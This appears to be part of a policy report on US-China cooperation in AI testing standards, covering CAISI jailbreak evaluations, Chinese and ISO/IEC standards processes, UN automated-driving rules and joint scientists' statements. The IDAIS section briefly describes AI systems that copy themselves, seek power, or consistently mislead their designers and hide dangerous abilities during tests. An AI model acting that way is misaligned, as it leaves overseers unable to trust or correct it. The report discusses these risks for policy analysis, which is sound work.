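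Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates" and linked continued American leadership to "setting the standards". *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, similarly groups propaganda in the model's answers with the transfer of Americans' data to China and the alleged theft of American technology. A Chinese official who read these documents would have reason to doubt that an American jailbreak test had a purely technical purpose.

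CAISI kept a political measure in its next evaluation of a Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reports a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Party talking points a model agrees with. Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

Two reports from 2026 have no such score. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only capability and cost. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute published in July, covers the model's skill at cyberattacks and whether its safeguards prevented them. The same centre can evidently assess a Chinese model without grading its politics, but two narrow reports are too few to establish that it has stopped doing so.

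### One answer and two grades

Chinese and American testers could give the same answer opposite grades. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that researchers asked an open DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uighurs. Its answer was that there was no evidence the camps existed. Developers had *distilled* a second model from the first by training it on the first model's output. The second model's answer was that the evidence showed the state had held Uighurs in "internment-type facilities".

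The distilled model's answer would probably fail a Chinese test for harm to the national image, while the original model's answer is the sort that CAISI counts against a model. DeepSeek helped draft GB/T 45654, a standard under which an answer acceptable to CAISI would probably count as unsafe.

This political disagreement is also about a fact. Satellite images, leaked Chinese documents and the testimony of former detainees show that the camps existed. If the two governments left such questions out of a joint standard, they would be agreeing to keep quiet about something true. That may be reasonable in exchange for a test that keeps nerve-agent recipes from terrorists, but it would be misleading to call the standard neutral.

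### Policy inside a technical text

Technical standards can shape policy, as a dispute over face recognition shows. In December 2019 the *Financial Times*, citing leaked documents, reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for face recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The United States had blacklisted Dahua two months earlier. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, so the companies could influence what their future customers would ask for.

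Human rights advocates objected that the drafts went beyond technical requirements and set out uses, such as police checks on people in public places. Their objection partly supports the claim that technical agreement can be kept apart from disputes over values, because they assumed that a line exists between specification and policy and that the drafts had crossed it. For example, a common image format lets one company's camera work with another's database, but a description of police comparing passers-by with a blacklist gives a ministry a reason to buy both.

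A technical specification can build in a policy choice even if it doesn't say how a system will be used. If it requires a database to have a field for ethnicity, every system that complies will be able to sort people by ethnicity, even if the specification has a preamble about human rights.

Reliability tests are less exposed to this problem than design specifications because they measure how well a system works without prescribing what it does. But they can still influence what companies develop. A face recognition test that uses only pictures from street cameras rewards companies for improving surveillance, while one that uses passport photographs rewards them for improving border gates.

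### Respectability for surveillance

Critics also fear that technical cooperation makes surveillance and censorship more respectable. A company can show a good score on an international test to buyers who don't ask what the test left out. Yitu, for example, publicised its high rankings in NIST's face recognition tests. NIST had measured only accuracy, but a police force could easily take a ranking by an American government institute as a more general endorsement.

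Governments can gain in the same way. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement of version 2.0, which describes the framework as a step towards a governance model that "transcends borders". Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic, but if the United States signed a related standard, that would help Chinese regulators present their whole system, including its controls on speech, as normal international practice.

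American experts would also find it difficult to avoid the people responsible for those controls. Leading universities and AI companies helped draft GB/T 45654, but so did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. Many of the Chinese engineers who know most about testing a chatbot's refusals learned to do so under rules that require chatbots to refuse some requests on political grounds.

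Nobody knows how much respectability a shared test confers. The US blacklisting of SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu suggests that a government can test a company's products and still condemn how they are used. China also built its surveillance system without a joint reliability standard with the United States.

A user in China who wants an uncensored account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown can try the same jailbreaks on a chatbot as a terrorist who wants a recipe for a nerve agent. Training that makes the chatbot refuse the terrorist more reliably can also make it more likely to refuse the other user. If the American government helped Chinese developers prevent jailbreaks, it would both reduce the risk of misuse and strengthen censorship.

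### Limits on what a standard covers

Supporters can reply that a standard need not cover everything. The UN driving rules leave out who may sell cars where, and a chatbot standard could leave out political speech. It might cover only instructions for making weapons of mass destruction or carrying out serious cyberattacks. Both versions of TC260's framework list AI's help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a danger. A short list would also suit Washington, which rejects global governance of AI, better than a broad framework.

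The limit has to name acts precisely. "Instructions for culturing anthrax" means much the same in both countries, but "extremism" does not, because Chinese authorities have applied that word to ordinary religious practice among Uighurs. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 lists the promotion of terrorism or extremism as one category, next to separatism. If a joint standard borrowed that heading, the two countries would have to settle what counts as extremism, which is the kind of dispute the limit was meant to exclude.

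Cyberattacks are harder to define, since the same request may come from a criminal or from an engineer testing a company's defences. Both governments also have their own hackers, whom they would presumably exempt.

A limited scope also applies only to what the two governments test together. A developer can still use what it learns about refusing anthrax requests to make its models refuse political requests more firmly. Even a standard that only describes how to measure refusals helps somewhat with this.

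### A shared method without shared questions

A method-only standard would let each government supply its own list of forbidden requests. The standard would specify how many requests to send, which ways of disguising them to try, how graders decide that a model has complied, and how to check that the model still answers harmless questions. China's standard already works partly this way, since providers build their own question banks within the official categories.

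Much of the useful mathematics does not depend on what is on the list. The Chinese appendix has testers sample at least 300 of the questions that a model should refuse. If they sample exactly 300 and require a 95 per cent refusal rate, a model can answer up to 15 and still pass. Because of chance variation, a model that would refuse 95 per cent of such questions in the long run passes about 57 per cent of the time. A model that would refuse 92 per cent passes only about 3 per cent of the time. These figures hold whether the questions are about anthrax or Tibet, and engineers from both countries could use them to choose a better sample size.

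Leaving the list blank makes scores hard to compare, however. CAISI's figures of 94 and 8 per cent are comparable because its testers tried the same kind of malicious request on each model. If Beijing reported that a model resisted 99 per cent of jailbreaks on a secret list, Washington would not know whether the model was safe or only followed Beijing's rules.

Leaving the list blank also makes it easier to give censorship respectability, since a censor could fill the list with political questions and truthfully announce that a model met an international standard. The two governments could reduce this risk by requiring developers to publish the categories they tested and a separate score for each. Foreign buyers would then see categories such as "harm to the national image" in the results, though this might not embarrass anyone, because China already publishes those categories.

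### Different pass marks in different countries

The remaining option is to let each country set its own pass mark. This works for cars because a government can refuse to approve a vehicle that meets only another country's lower mark. It can also work for political content, since developers can adapt a model to each market. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched far more Party talking points in Chinese than in English, and the distilled DeepSeek model shows that other developers can change a model's political answers without building a new one from scratch.

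Separate pass marks do not address dangers that cross borders. If one army accepts a high rate of misidentification, the other country's civilians may be harmed, however strict their own army is. Models with open weights pose the same problem because anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek's downloads rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days. A stricter American pass mark would not have stopped criminals in America or elsewhere from obtaining such a model.

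For these dangers the two governments would need a common minimum standard, to which each could add stricter requirements. They would have to agree on how often a model may give usable help to someone making a biological weapon, and on how to test models whose users can remove the safeguards. This goes beyond the separability claim, because the governments would have to negotiate the pass mark as well as the method. But they wouldn't have to agree about political speech, and each could want the minimum for its own protection.

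## How standards bodies work with rivals at the table

American and Chinese engineers already write AI standards together, mainly in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee. An American body runs the secretariat, and the chair was a senior director at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei when he took the post. Years of sanctions and export controls have not ended this work. But SC 42's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and countries that write rules together may not all adopt them. China and the United States both helped write the UN rules on automated driving, for example, and China has already turned them into a mandatory national standard, but the United States probably never will.

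### From a proposal to a published standard

The members of ISO and the IEC are national bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States, while China's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration. Companies take part by lending engineers to the national delegations. A committee's *participating members* are the countries that have agreed to work and vote in it.

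A standard usually goes through five stages:

1. *Proposal.* A national body suggests a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts.
2. *Drafting.* A working group of these experts writes the text. A convenor runs the meetings and an editor looks after the draft.
3. *Comments.* Each country has a *mirror committee*, a domestic group that follows the international one, reviews its drafts and sends objections. The working group revises the text until it reaches consensus, which means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a major point. Consensus does not require unanimity.
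4. *National vote.* The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count.
5. *Publication.* ISO and the IEC publish the standard and later review it to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

Suppose 32 participating members vote on a robustness standard and no other country does. Nine votes against, more than a quarter, would block it. China or the United States would need eight allies to stop a text it disliked and 23 to pass one it wanted. In practice, a serious objection from either would probably lead the working group to change the draft long before the vote. That may be one reason the robustness standards let whoever applies them set the pass mark, since a fixed number would give every country something to object to.

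Developing a standard takes from 18 months to three years or longer, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, who call the debates "mind-numbingly technical". AI developers may replace a model several times before a standard for testing it appears. Technical specifications and technical reports, which make up much of SC 42's work on reliability, don't need a full national vote and can appear sooner.

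### Why a voluntary standard matters for trade

Trade law gives companies a reason to send engineers to these meetings. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or unsuitable for a legitimate aim. If China required imported X-ray software to pass a robustness test, and an ISO/IEC standard described such a test, Chinese regulators would have to base their test on it or justify a different one. A company that already uses the standard method could sell in many countries without redesigning its product for each.

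The agreement counts national security as a legitimate aim, which leaves room for measures such as the American ban on Chinese driving software. It also doesn't cover the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so defence ministries don't face the commercial pressure that leads car makers and software companies to take part in standards bodies.

Governments can also abuse standards bodies. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China could push a domestic standard through a weak international body and then require foreign companies to follow it as an "international" standard. They see this danger mainly at the International Telecommunication Union, where governments are the members and the procedures are looser than ISO's.

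### SC 42 and its leaders

ISO and the IEC set up SC 42 in October 2017 under Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which handles information technology. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reports that countries fought hard over the secretariat, which guides the committee's work, and that ANSI won. As a consolation of sorts for China, Beijing hosted the first meeting in April 2018 and Wael Diab of Huawei became chair. Nineteen countries were full members, including China, Russia and the United States. ISO still lists ANSI as the secretariat, and Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

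ISO links 59 of SC 42's standards to the UN's development goals, which gives a rough idea of the subcommittee's output. The committees for nuclear power station instruments, railway equipment and aircraft can access SC 42's documents, so its definitions can reach industries where a failure may kill people.

In 2018, Ding and colleagues worried about the committee's scope, which seemed likely to extend to algorithmic bias and other social questions. They thought China's strong early role could let it influence ethical norms as well as engineering. Most of the projects that Chinese experts have led since then are narrower. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), by the office of Europe's standards expert in China, lists eleven of these projects, six published and five in progress. Seven concern data quality, computing hardware, computational methods, the description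 and training of models, or ways of organising knowledge for machines.

A few of the Chinese-led projects bear on reliability. TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and Chinese experts are leading its extension to other tasks. TS 8200 (2024) covers the controllability of automated systems. TS 25568, still in draft, gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. The list of Chinese-led projects does not include the 24029 series on robustness, the 42119 series on testing or TS 25570 on reliability assessment. Chinese experts have therefore led work on how to count a system's ordinary errors, but not the errors that appear when conditions change or someone attacks it.

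American experts are harder to credit with particular documents because ISO's public page on the committee does not name project editors. The clearest American contribution is ANSI's management of the committee. MLCommons, a US-based benchmarking consortium, also has formal liaison status with SC 42 and is contributing to the 42119 series. Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's working groups, on data and on computational approaches, and more than 100 have registered to take part.

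### Borrowing a framework and changing the contents

China's mirror committee is also called SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs its secretariat. According to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), the committee had 27 working groups and 602 member companies in July 2025. It had adopted ISO/IEC standards on AI terminology and management systems, and planned to adopt others faster. It also wanted to submit more proposals and turn Chinese standards into international ones.

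Often, though, Chinese engineers borrow a framework and rewrite its contents. In December 2025, SESEC watched a working group discuss a Chinese national standard on generative AI risks. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, were also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25568 and had used its framework. They expected to change the technical specifications so heavily that the result would not count as even a modified adoption of the international text. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard before the international version to gain an early advantage. A product that met the Chinese standard would not necessarily meet the international one, even though the two documents would look alike.

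China's new standard on managing AI risk, GB/T 46347-2025, likewise takes its description of the risk-management process from an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, and adds a Chinese scoring system. European standards writers are drawing on the same ISO/IEC document, so SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) suggests that European companies may find much of the Chinese standard familiar. CESI plans to try out the Chinese standard in several industries, including defence, which gives some support to RAND's worry that even good risk management could help a rival's armed forces use more AI. But the ISO/IEC guidance is on public sale, so Chinese arms manufacturers could have used it without Washington's cooperation.

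China also depends less on foreign test methods than it used to. At the December meeting, Yang Lei of CESI said China had relied on other countries for chips, models and evaluation methods, but was moving towards a "closed-loop" system that would supply all three domestically. The number of standards in China's AI plan rose from 280 in July 2025 to 344 in December.

Exporters have the opposite interest. On 8 April 2026, CESI met in Beijing with more than 30 standards specialists from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime, along with officials from the industry and commerce ministries and the market regulator. They discussed the trouble Chinese AI companies have abroad because their products and practices don't match international standards, and concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets. A company that sells only in China can rely on a purely Chinese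 test, but one that wants customers in Germany or Brazil needs a test result those customers recognise.

### Meetings with Americans, Russians and Europeans

JTC 1, the parent committee of the international SC 42, met in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. More than 100 delegates attended, including Americans and Russians. According to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, which draws on a Chinese account, the 29 Chinese delegates obtained a new group, with a Chinese convenor, on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, and Chinese experts remained in charge of groups on smart cities and uncrewed aircraft. American, British and Japanese delegates questioned the scope of a Chinese-chaired subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, and a new group will try to clarify that scope.

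This was ordinary committee business, with the usual arguments over who does what. It is good evidence that rivals will keep meeting when political relations are poor, but much weaker evidence that they will agree on AI safety, because none of the listed outcomes concerned the reliability of AI systems.

European contacts with China have dealt more directly with AI reliability. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, reported in August 2026 that Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of their AI committee, had attended a conference in Shanghai in July. The visit included talks with CESI and the Chinese mirror committee about possible cooperation on testing, AI governance and methods of writing standards. Hallensleben told the conference that European work was expanding from trustworthiness and compliance to measurable quality and test methods. The announcement mentions no joint project,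 so the two sides may have done little more than exchange information.

### Two readings of China's rise

Some analysts regard China's growing role in standards bodies as a strategic threat. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, reports that China's leadership posts at ISO (committee secretariats and working-group convenorships) grew from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023.

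Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, treats this growth as part of industrial policy. Central and regional governments in China reward companies that lead the development of standards, and Beijing aims to lead more than 100 international projects by 2030. By September 2019, China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions. Clingendael argues that countries that adopt Chinese standards under these agreements become more likely to support them in international bodies. European and other practitioners also reported coordinated voting, which the rules forbid.

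Sheehan and Feldgoise think Washington has misread Chinese influence in standards bodies. They examined comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. Only one organisation described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise concede that companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. They also mention a press report that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal, but say American standards professionals told them privately that such episodes were exceptions.

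| China's position | Earlier | Later | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO secretariats and convenorships | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) | United States Studies Centre |
| ISO committees it takes part in | 465 (2005) | 778 (March 2025) | Sheehan and Feldgoise; Clingendael |
| ISO committee secretariats | 69 (2021) | 90 (March 2025) | Sheehan and Feldgoise; Clingendael |
| IEC committee secretariats | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) | United States Studies Centre |

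The United States Studies Centre found no sign yet that China had captured ISO or the IEC, though it thought the risk might grow. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. Countries outside both the OECD and China held 4.5 per cent, which leaves about 11.5 per cent for China. Based on patents and scientific papers, the centre would expect China to hold more posts and European countries fewer. The centre was more worried about the International Telecommunication Union, where Chinese companies' share of contributions to telecommunications standards rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021.

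Some of the reassuring evidence is now out of date, however. Sheehan and Feldgoise wrote in 2023 that China had slightly fewer ISO secretariats than in 2016 and ranked sixth. By March 2025, it had 90 and ranked third, just behind the United States with 92 and well behind Germany with 134.

None of these counts measures what people do with their posts. Voting records and proposals would be better evidence, and the centre recommends that standards bodies publish more of both. Nationality can also mislead, because a multinational company can pay for its employees to serve in several countries' delegations. The Huawei director who became chair of SC 42 also shared its leadership with an American secretariat. On the evidence so far, the fear of a Chinese takeover at ISO and the IEC looks exaggerated, but outsiders would struggle to detect subtler influence over a single document.

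Sheehan and Feldgoise's most useful argument is that industry's ability to ignore bad voluntary standards protects the system from manipulation. Many companies have ignored those of the International Telecommunication Union, for example. But companies can ignore a good safety standard just as easily, particularly if the tests are expensive, so somebody with power over them has to insist on it.

### What American engineers may share

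For several years, American export controls made it risky for American companies to attend standards meetings. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to send it American technology. Explaining a design in a committee meeting could count as sending technology to every listed company represented there. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies became less willing to meet in the United States.

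The department relaxed its rules in stages. A June 2020 exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates. A broader exemption in September 2022 covered many other listed organisations, but not those subject to certain additional controls. The department had added more than 400 names to that excluded group since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present.

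In July 2024 the US Commerce Department removed qualifying standards work from its export regulations. The technology involved must generally be absent from the department's control list or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, though some encryption is also allowed. The work must also concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. Testing whether products comply with an existing standard qualifies too. Under this rule, an American engineer can explain a draft method for testing image recognition to an engineer from SenseTime, which has been on the department's Entity List since 2019. Technology under stricter controls, such as missile guidance, still requires a licence.

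The department's reason was competitive. It concluded that the danger of giving up American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies. One commenter's argument was closer to the case for shared reliability: some large listed companies find security flaws in widely used products, and they may keep those discoveries to themselves if they cannot take part.

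The same bureau of the Commerce Department later barred Chinese driving software from new American cars. The two decisions are compatible because a Chinese engineer who helps write a test for a braking system learns how Americans measure failures but gains no access to anyone's car.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Unlike SC 42, the UN vehicle forum has governments as its members and writes its texts for regulators to use. Governments led the group that drafted the driving rules, and car industry associations helped run it. The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in its last two years, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

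The forum adopted the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted in favour, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The American delegate thanked the contributors, and the Chinese delegate said China was willing to implement the rules and keep working on them.

The regulation centres on the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that its system is safe enough. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the manufacturer first describes the conditions for which it designed the system, such as road types, speeds, weather and lighting. Engineers then identify hazards and show, with evidence from tests, that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". Regulators can examine whether a simulator is good enough to support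 these claims and can order more tests. Independent auditors also check how the manufacturer manages safety. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must update its hazard assessment with what it learns from safety problems.

The requirements for driving are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical limit on collisions and required no particular technology. Governments could therefore agree on what evidence a manufacturer should produce and still disagree about how much risk is reasonable. The two countries might do something similar for other kinds of AI, using a shared method but setting separate pass marks.

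Negotiators still had to settle some definitions, and countries did not always split over them along political lines. In May 2026 the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed that the term "other road user" include animals. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the question until after the vote.

### Two agreements and two national outcomes

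The forum adopted the driving rules under two treaties, and the United States and China belong only to the weaker one, the 1998 Agreement. Under the stronger 1958 Agreement, a government authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other parties that apply the same UN regulation recognise the approval. The 1998 Agreement does not provide for this recognition. A Chinese approval therefore gives a manufacturer no right to sell the car in America, which helps explain how the United States could support the rules while its market was largely closed.

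According to the Council of the EU, parties to the 1958 Agreement adopt regulations by a qualified majority, while parties to the 1998 Agreement adopt them by consensus.

| Document | What adoption requires | Can Washington or Beijing block it alone? | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No | None, unless a law or contract adopts it |
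| UN global technical regulation (1998) | Consensus of the parties voting | Yes | Parties in favour begin considering it for national law |
| UN regulation (1958) | A qualified majority of the parties voting | No, as neither is a party | Parties that apply it recognise one another's approvals |

Either country could have blocked the global driving rules, but neither did. Their votes are stronger evidence of agreement than anything in SC 42, where a standard can pass even if one large country objects.

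China moved quickly to make its version binding. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published a draft on 16 June and took comments until 24 June, the day of the UN vote. The ministry announced the final standard on 4 August. It applies from 1 July 2027 to passenger and goods vehicles that can drive themselves under limited conditions (Levels 3 and 4), but excludes automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It requires the same kinds of test as the UN rules. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, according to TechNode.

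The American response has been much slower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which leads the American delegation, asked for public comments on the draft in January. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that after adoption, each party should begin a national process to incorporate some or all of the text. A party that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. A government's duty is to consider the rules, which it can do without changing its law.

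Sidley predicted that the United States would "almost certainly" not write the UN text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A requirement to avoid "unreasonable" risk without a numerical limit is hard to reconcile with that law. The flexibility that helped so many governments agree on the text therefore makes it harder for the United States to adopt.

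Manufacturers in China will have a legal duty to apply rules that the United States helped write but does not impose at home. Chinese industry will bear the cost, which might please an American who worries about relative gains, but it may also benefit, because experience with the safety case should help Chinese manufacturers win approval in Europe and other markets that use the same rules. American exporters will have to learn the method anyway.

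In November 2026, after the vote, the United States and China joined five other parties in asking the forum to authorise a second phase of work on the rules, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an online tracker. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules the beginning of a framework and warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology is safe. Nobody yet knows whether a Chinese and a European regulator would judge the same safety case in the same way.

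### What a regulator adds

Medical devices are a smaller example of technical agreement among regulators. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American and Chinese regulators, published ten guiding principles for machine learning, building on a list that American, British and Canadian regulators issued in 2021. Under the principles, developers should keep test data separate from training data, test under clinically relevant conditions and monitor devices after sale. They should also assess how well the person and the software perform together. Standard benchmarks failed to predict this in the British trial of medical chatbots. The principles do not bind anyone directly or set pass marks, but each regulator decides which devices companies may sell in its country, so it can ask for evidence on every point.

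A regulator can demand documents, send auditors and recall a product, so a manufacturer cannot treat its tests as optional. Nobody in SC 42 has that kind of power over Huawei or an American AI company. The car and medical regulators had used their authority to inspect brakes and pacemakers for decades before they dealt with AI, and their governments had worked together on vehicle rules under the 1998 Agreement since 2000. The driving rules built on that relationship, much of which a forum for general-purpose models would have to create from the start.

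Even binding rules leave each government in charge of its own inspections. Chinese officials will be able to examine the safety cases for cars on Chinese roads, but the UN rules don't entitle American officials to read them. This hardly matters to Washington when the system is a delivery van, but it would matter a great deal for a missile-warning system. Armies also lack the usual incentives to meet a standard, because no outside regulator can stop them from using a system that has not passed its tests, and they are not trying to sell it abroad. A defence ministry could copy an ISO/IEC test method into its contracts to protect its own soldiers, but its rival would have no way of knowing whether the contractors had followed it.

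## What Chinese and Western AI safety researchers have agreed on

Prominent Chinese and Western AI researchers have signed five joint statements on AI safety since 2023, and all five call for testing advanced models. The signatories mostly want to know whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and have paid much less attention to whether it does its ordinary job consistently. Unlike the members of the UN vehicle forum, they represent only themselves, so any effect depends on persuading governments.

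### How experts might persuade governments

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas explained such persuasion with the idea of an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials who face a problem they don't understand turn to these experts. If experts in rival countries give the same advice, their governments may adopt compatible policies.

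Haas's best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean. From the 1970s, marine scientists and UN officials helped bring governments, including those of Israel and several Arab states, into a joint clean-up plan. Haas found that support for the plan was strongest where the scientists had gained influence inside their own governments.

A meeting between scientists and ministers shows that the scientists have access, but not that they influence policy. An official text that repeated a distinctive phrase from the scientists' statement would be stronger evidence, if somebody could show how the phrase got there, for instance through a signatory who helped draft both. A government that changed its plans on the scientists' advice would be better evidence still. Even then, scientists and officials may both be reacting to the same event, such as the release of a model that is good at hacking. Officials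 may also have held the view first and favoured experts who shared it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A non-profit organisation, the Safe AI Forum, runs the meetings.

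The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories asked governments to register powerful models and require independent audits, and called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They dealt directly with robustness in only one sentence, asking for it against both "malicious actors and rare failure modes".

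In March 2024 a larger group met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
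- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The last line would rule out a model that consistently hid dangerous abilities during tests. The signatories wanted developers to show, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the lines. For language models, developers can so far offer little beyond experiments. The signatories also proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met global standards. This would transfer a lot of power over trade, so few governments would regard it as low politics.

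In Venice that September, the group came closest to the kind of work standards bodies do. Gardels reproduces its recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They proposed light testing for models below an agreed level of capability and a safety case for those above it, as in the UN driving rules. They also proposed that a model should shut down safely if someone used it outside the conditions its safety case covered.

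The Venice group wanted countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks, even if the details varied. The United States and China have not accepted such recognition even for cars. The group also asked for research on ways for one state to check another's safety claims, including through hardware on AI chips.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. IDAIS reports that the signatories asked for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and systems that are safe by design. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate standards.

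The fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. It focused on AI-assisted attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration's full text is in the university's bilingual announcement, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and terrorists with minimal resources would have some of a state's hacking abilities. They recommended that leading AI countries each build the capacity to test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also called for a legal compact under which models above a certain capability would be tested before release and delayed if necessary.

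| Meeting | Testing and assurance | Limits on AI and new powers over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Independent audits; robustness to attacks and rare failures | Registration of powerful models; shutdown at a red line |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red teaming; proof of safety from developers | Five red lines; market access that depends on an audit |
| Venice, 2024 | Safety cases; monitoring; mutual recognition | An international body; checks on other states' claims |
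| Shanghai, 2025 | Evaluations and monitoring of advanced models | Verifiable red lines and a body to coordinate them |
| London, 2026 | National capacity to test for cyber and biological dangers | A legal compact that can delay a release |

In all five statements, testing serves mainly to enforce a limit. A government could adopt the test methods without accepting that a bad result should stop a release, but the signatories want governments to do both. The London recommendation on national testing would suit rivals best because each country would build its own laboratory and would only have to coordinate with the others.

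The dialogues are some evidence against the claim that rivals find it easiest to begin with reliability, because these researchers began with catastrophic risks and quickly agreed on them. One explanation is that a runaway AI or an engineered plague would threaten both countries, whereas a faulty chatbot in one hardly affects the other. Another is that signatories give up very little by endorsing red lines, while a reliability standard may cost manufacturers money as soon as a regulator adopts it.

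### Agreement on what to study

A second group of researchers has agreed on a research agenda, which requires less political agreement than a set of limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore that April. It covers auditing, benchmarks and metrology (the science of measurement), as well as loss of control.

Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the 2026 edition. Its contributors include employees of Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, all in a personal capacity. The list also includes staff of public bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the EU, but nobody from the American government. Two contributors are researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to China's industry ministry.

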